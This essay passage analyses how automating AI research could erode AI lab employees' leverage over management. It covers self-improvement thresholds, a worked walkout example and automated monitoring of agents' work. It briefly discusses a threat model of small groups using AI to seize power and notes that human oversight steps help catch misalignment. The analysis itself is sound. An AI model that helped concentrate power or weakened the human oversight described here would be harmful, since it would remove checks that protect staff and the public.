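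Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) make a more general version of this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups*, which is about how a small group could use AI to seize power. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and has to worry that they might refuse orders. Leaders who could give those jobs to AI systems would no longer face that check.

An executive who wants to remove a safeguard has to find engineers willing to do it, which gives employees a check on management. The company wouldn't have to automate every job to remove that check. If AI let 50 people do the work of 1,000, management could keep 50 who agreed with it.

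### How much of the research AI does

The most direct figure comes from Anthropic, which reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* The measure uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). "Leads" is AL4, where AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at least at AL3, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction. Claude had not reached AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured.

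Somebody still had to set and supervise each task, so the 26% doesn't mean that Anthropic could do without a quarter of its researchers. Anthropic also produced the figure itself, from Slack messages and other internal records. It acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for this and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

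OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation were working 3.1 days for every day of human work. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

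Outsiders can't easily check either company's claims. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence is insufficient to measure or forecast automated AI research. Most of that evidence comes from patchy, voluntary releases by the companies.

### Why progress is not yet self-sustaining

AI that speeds up research could produce better AI, which would speed up research further. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when this loop could keep accelerating without any growth in human labour or computing power. In simplified form, their condition is

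r × e × c > 1

where r is the return to research effort in better algorithms, e is how much research effort increases as AI becomes more capable, and c is how much more capable AI becomes as its algorithms improve. They put r at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, and c at about 6.5. The loop is then self-sustaining if e is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests, must make research at least 15% more productive.

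The gain so far seems to be smaller than 15% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that they produce about four times as much with Claude's help. If that gain came from the 16 points, each point added about 9%. At 15% a point, the total gain would have been about ninefold.

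Even fourfold is probably too high. It is the median guess of 130 employees, and Anthropic expects the true figure to be lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites earlier METR research on the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such surveys. But Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence for e and think it is probably rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

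Staff could lose leverage without any such acceleration. A company might make steady progress with far fewer people, or make faster progress by buying chips instead of hiring. The 15% threshold is therefore a poor guide to when a walkout would stop being effective.

### People as the bottleneck

Automating part of the work can also make the remaining people more valuable. When a company speeds up one stage of a process, the slowest remaining stage limits the overall pace (Amdahl's law). The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review became the constraint. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. That figure overstates the gain in useful work, but losing one engineer probably delays more work than it used to.

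Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a possible future in which people still choose the direction of research and judge the results, but a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or more. Each person would account for at least 100 times as much output, so a resignation could do enormous damage if nobody else could take over.

But AI is also starting to do the work at the bottleneck. Claude now reviews proposed changes to Anthropic's code, and the company estimates that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat website. People still have to find the other two-thirds, and engineers who review code will have less leverage as that share shrinks.

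### A company that loses 30% of its researchers

An example with invented numbers shows how much the bottleneck matters. A company has 1,000 researchers who each do one unit of work a year, and AI agents that together do another 3,000. Each project takes 40 units, so the company finishes 100 projects a year. Then 300 researchers leave.

If agents can do any part of a project, the company has 3,700 units left and finishes 92.5 projects. If every project needs 10 units of work from people, the remaining 700 researchers can finish only 70. The first row of the table shows the same company before it had any agents.

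| Situation | Projects before | Projects after | Projects lost | Fall in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI agents | 25 | 17.5 | 7.5 | 30% |
| Agents can do any of the work | 100 | 92.5 | 7.5 | 7.5% |
| Every project needs a human step | 100 | 70 | 30 | 30% |

The company loses four times as many projects to the same walkout when people are the bottleneck. Where agents can do everything, it could also make up the whole loss by running 10% more of them, but extra agents wouldn't help if every project needed a human step.

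That larger loss could be smaller in two cases. The company could check work less carefully, cutting the human step from 10 units to 7, so that 700 people could still complete 100 projects. Computing power may also already be the tighter limit. If the company had enough chips for only 80 projects a year, it would need only 800 of its researchers, and losing 300 would reduce its output from 80 projects to 70, or by 12.5%.

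Real companies probably fall somewhere between the two cases. Cunningham and colleagues use a standard economic result: if a company divides its research budget efficiently, the share it spends on staff shows how much its research effort would fall if some of them left. They cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training a model. If that share stayed the same as people left, losing 30% of them would reduce research effort by about 11%. But the 2024 estimate is from before coding agents became common, and the calculation treats all researchers as alike, when a walkout by the 300 who were hardest to replace would do much more damage.

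### Who would keep leverage longest

Engineers who mainly write code will probably lose leverage first. Large petitions would then have less influence, because fewer of the signers could delay the company's work.

Senior researchers should keep their power longer, because Anthropic thinks people are still better at choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. It tested Claude on 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and had another copy of Claude judge whether the model or the person suggested the better next step. Its best model won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The test favours Claude, since every human choice in it had room for improvement, but the trend suggests that this advantage is shrinking too. A company also needs only a few people to set its direction, so it could pay them extremely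 well or choose people who share management's views.

Agents already do part of infrastructure staff's work. OpenAI describes them as excellent at fixing problems with its research systems, and one team has stopped holding help sessions for researchers. Control over access is harder to give to agents. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service its training ran on and restored it with tighter restrictions. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) fell sharply while teams adapted. Management ordered the shutdown, but it showed how much research depends on the people who run secure systems. The attack also gave OpenAI good reason not to let agents set their own permissions.

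A refusal to work on a single model would be less effective. When OpenAI put extra restrictions on Astra in August, the computing power used for training and experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. But researchers moved to other models, which made up for about 85% of the fall. If staff refused to work on one dangerous model, the company might use its chips on another.

The leverage of employees who certify safety depends on whether a law or only company policy requires their approval. AI already does most of the routine checking. Anthropic's monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' work a week for further automated review, and about 50 cases reach a person, Mint reported. If a law required a named employee to sign off on each model, the company couldn't automate that signature however good its models became, and these employees could keep leverage longer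 than anyone else. If only company policy required the signature, management could change the policy, as Google did with its weapons pledge, and the people who control access to the computers would probably keep leverage longest.

### Automation as a workplace issue

Staff could use the leverage they still have to bargain over automation itself, which Alexander recommends as a first issue.

They could begin by asking for information, as he suggests. Cunningham and colleagues list figures they think companies could publish, including how research spending divides between people, experiments and AI agents, and what share of technical advances AI produces. OpenAI already says governments should require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, so its management would find it awkward to refuse. The answers would also show staff how much the company still depended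 on them.

A more ambitious demand would be to keep a human step in research, such as requiring a person to understand and approve every change to how a model learns. This would protect jobs and help people notice misalignment. Management would give up little by agreeing while it still needed people for that step. Once agents could do the step faster, keeping the promise would slow research, and staff would have less power to enforce it. They would therefore want the requirement in a contract or a law before then.

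Employees' shares make collective action harder to organise. Suppose an engineer earns $500,000 a year and owns $5 million of shares. If automating research doubled the value of her shares and put her out of work, she would gain $5 million and come out ahead unless she lost more than ten years' pay. Some of her colleagues would have fewer shares, and so more reason to oppose the automation.

Automation may also weaken the friendships that organisers rely on. One employee told Anthropic that work used to depend on small favours, such as helping a colleague get a script running. The employee said Claude is faster, but each request to it is "a lost bid for human collaboration". At OpenAI, researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main channels where they ask other teams for help. People who rarely need each other's help may be slower to learn who shares their worries, or to trust a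 colleague who says she will walk out.

### Whether the chance will close within a year

Astral Codex Ten warns that researchers could start to become dispensable in 2027, which is slightly earlier than the companies' own timetables. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and it expects people to supervise that system. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, put the chance that AI could build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60%, as Cunningham and colleagues note. Anthropic's figure rose quickly in six months, but only for work that people still supervised. Most researchers seem unlikely to be dispensable by the end of 2027, though some engineers might be.

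Employees' leverage could fall sooner than that because management looks ahead. In the earlier example, each of twelve researchers would cost the company $30 million by leaving. Suppose that figure represents three years of work worth $10 million a year. If management expects agents to take over after one year, L falls from $360 million to $120 million. At a one in four chance that the twelve leave, the threat is worth $30 million, still enough to win a demand that costs the company $20 million. But winning a delay that costs the company $1 billion would take 400 people instead of 134.

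The last year of human research might also be unusually valuable. If companies were racing to automate research and each researcher's work that year was worth $40 million, L would rise to $480 million. Employees' leverage could therefore peak shortly before it collapsed. This possibility supports Alexander's advice to organise soon, even if his date is too early, and makes slow legal remedies less useful.

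Several observations would suggest that leverage was falling, although each could have another cause.

| Observation | Other possible cause |
|---|---|
| Models come out on schedule after many researchers leave | The models were nearly finished |
| Pay offers to researchers fall | Investors have become more cautious |
| A company dismisses a whole technical team and no project slips | The team's work was already ending |
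| Agents need less help with long tasks | People have stopped checking them carefully |

The release of GPT-6.2 Astra soon after OpenAI's October dismissals is weak evidence that researchers have lost their leverage, because the main job of the three researchers wasn't to make models more capable. The pay packages that Curi described suggest that companies still badly needed their best people in 2026. But pay for a few top researchers could stay high after most had lost their leverage, so the median offer would be more informative.

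Companies could measure their dependence on researchers more directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The same survey could ask what would happen if 30% of their researchers left. Managers who expected to lose 30% of their output would have good reason to negotiate, while those who expected to lose 5% could probably wait out a strike.
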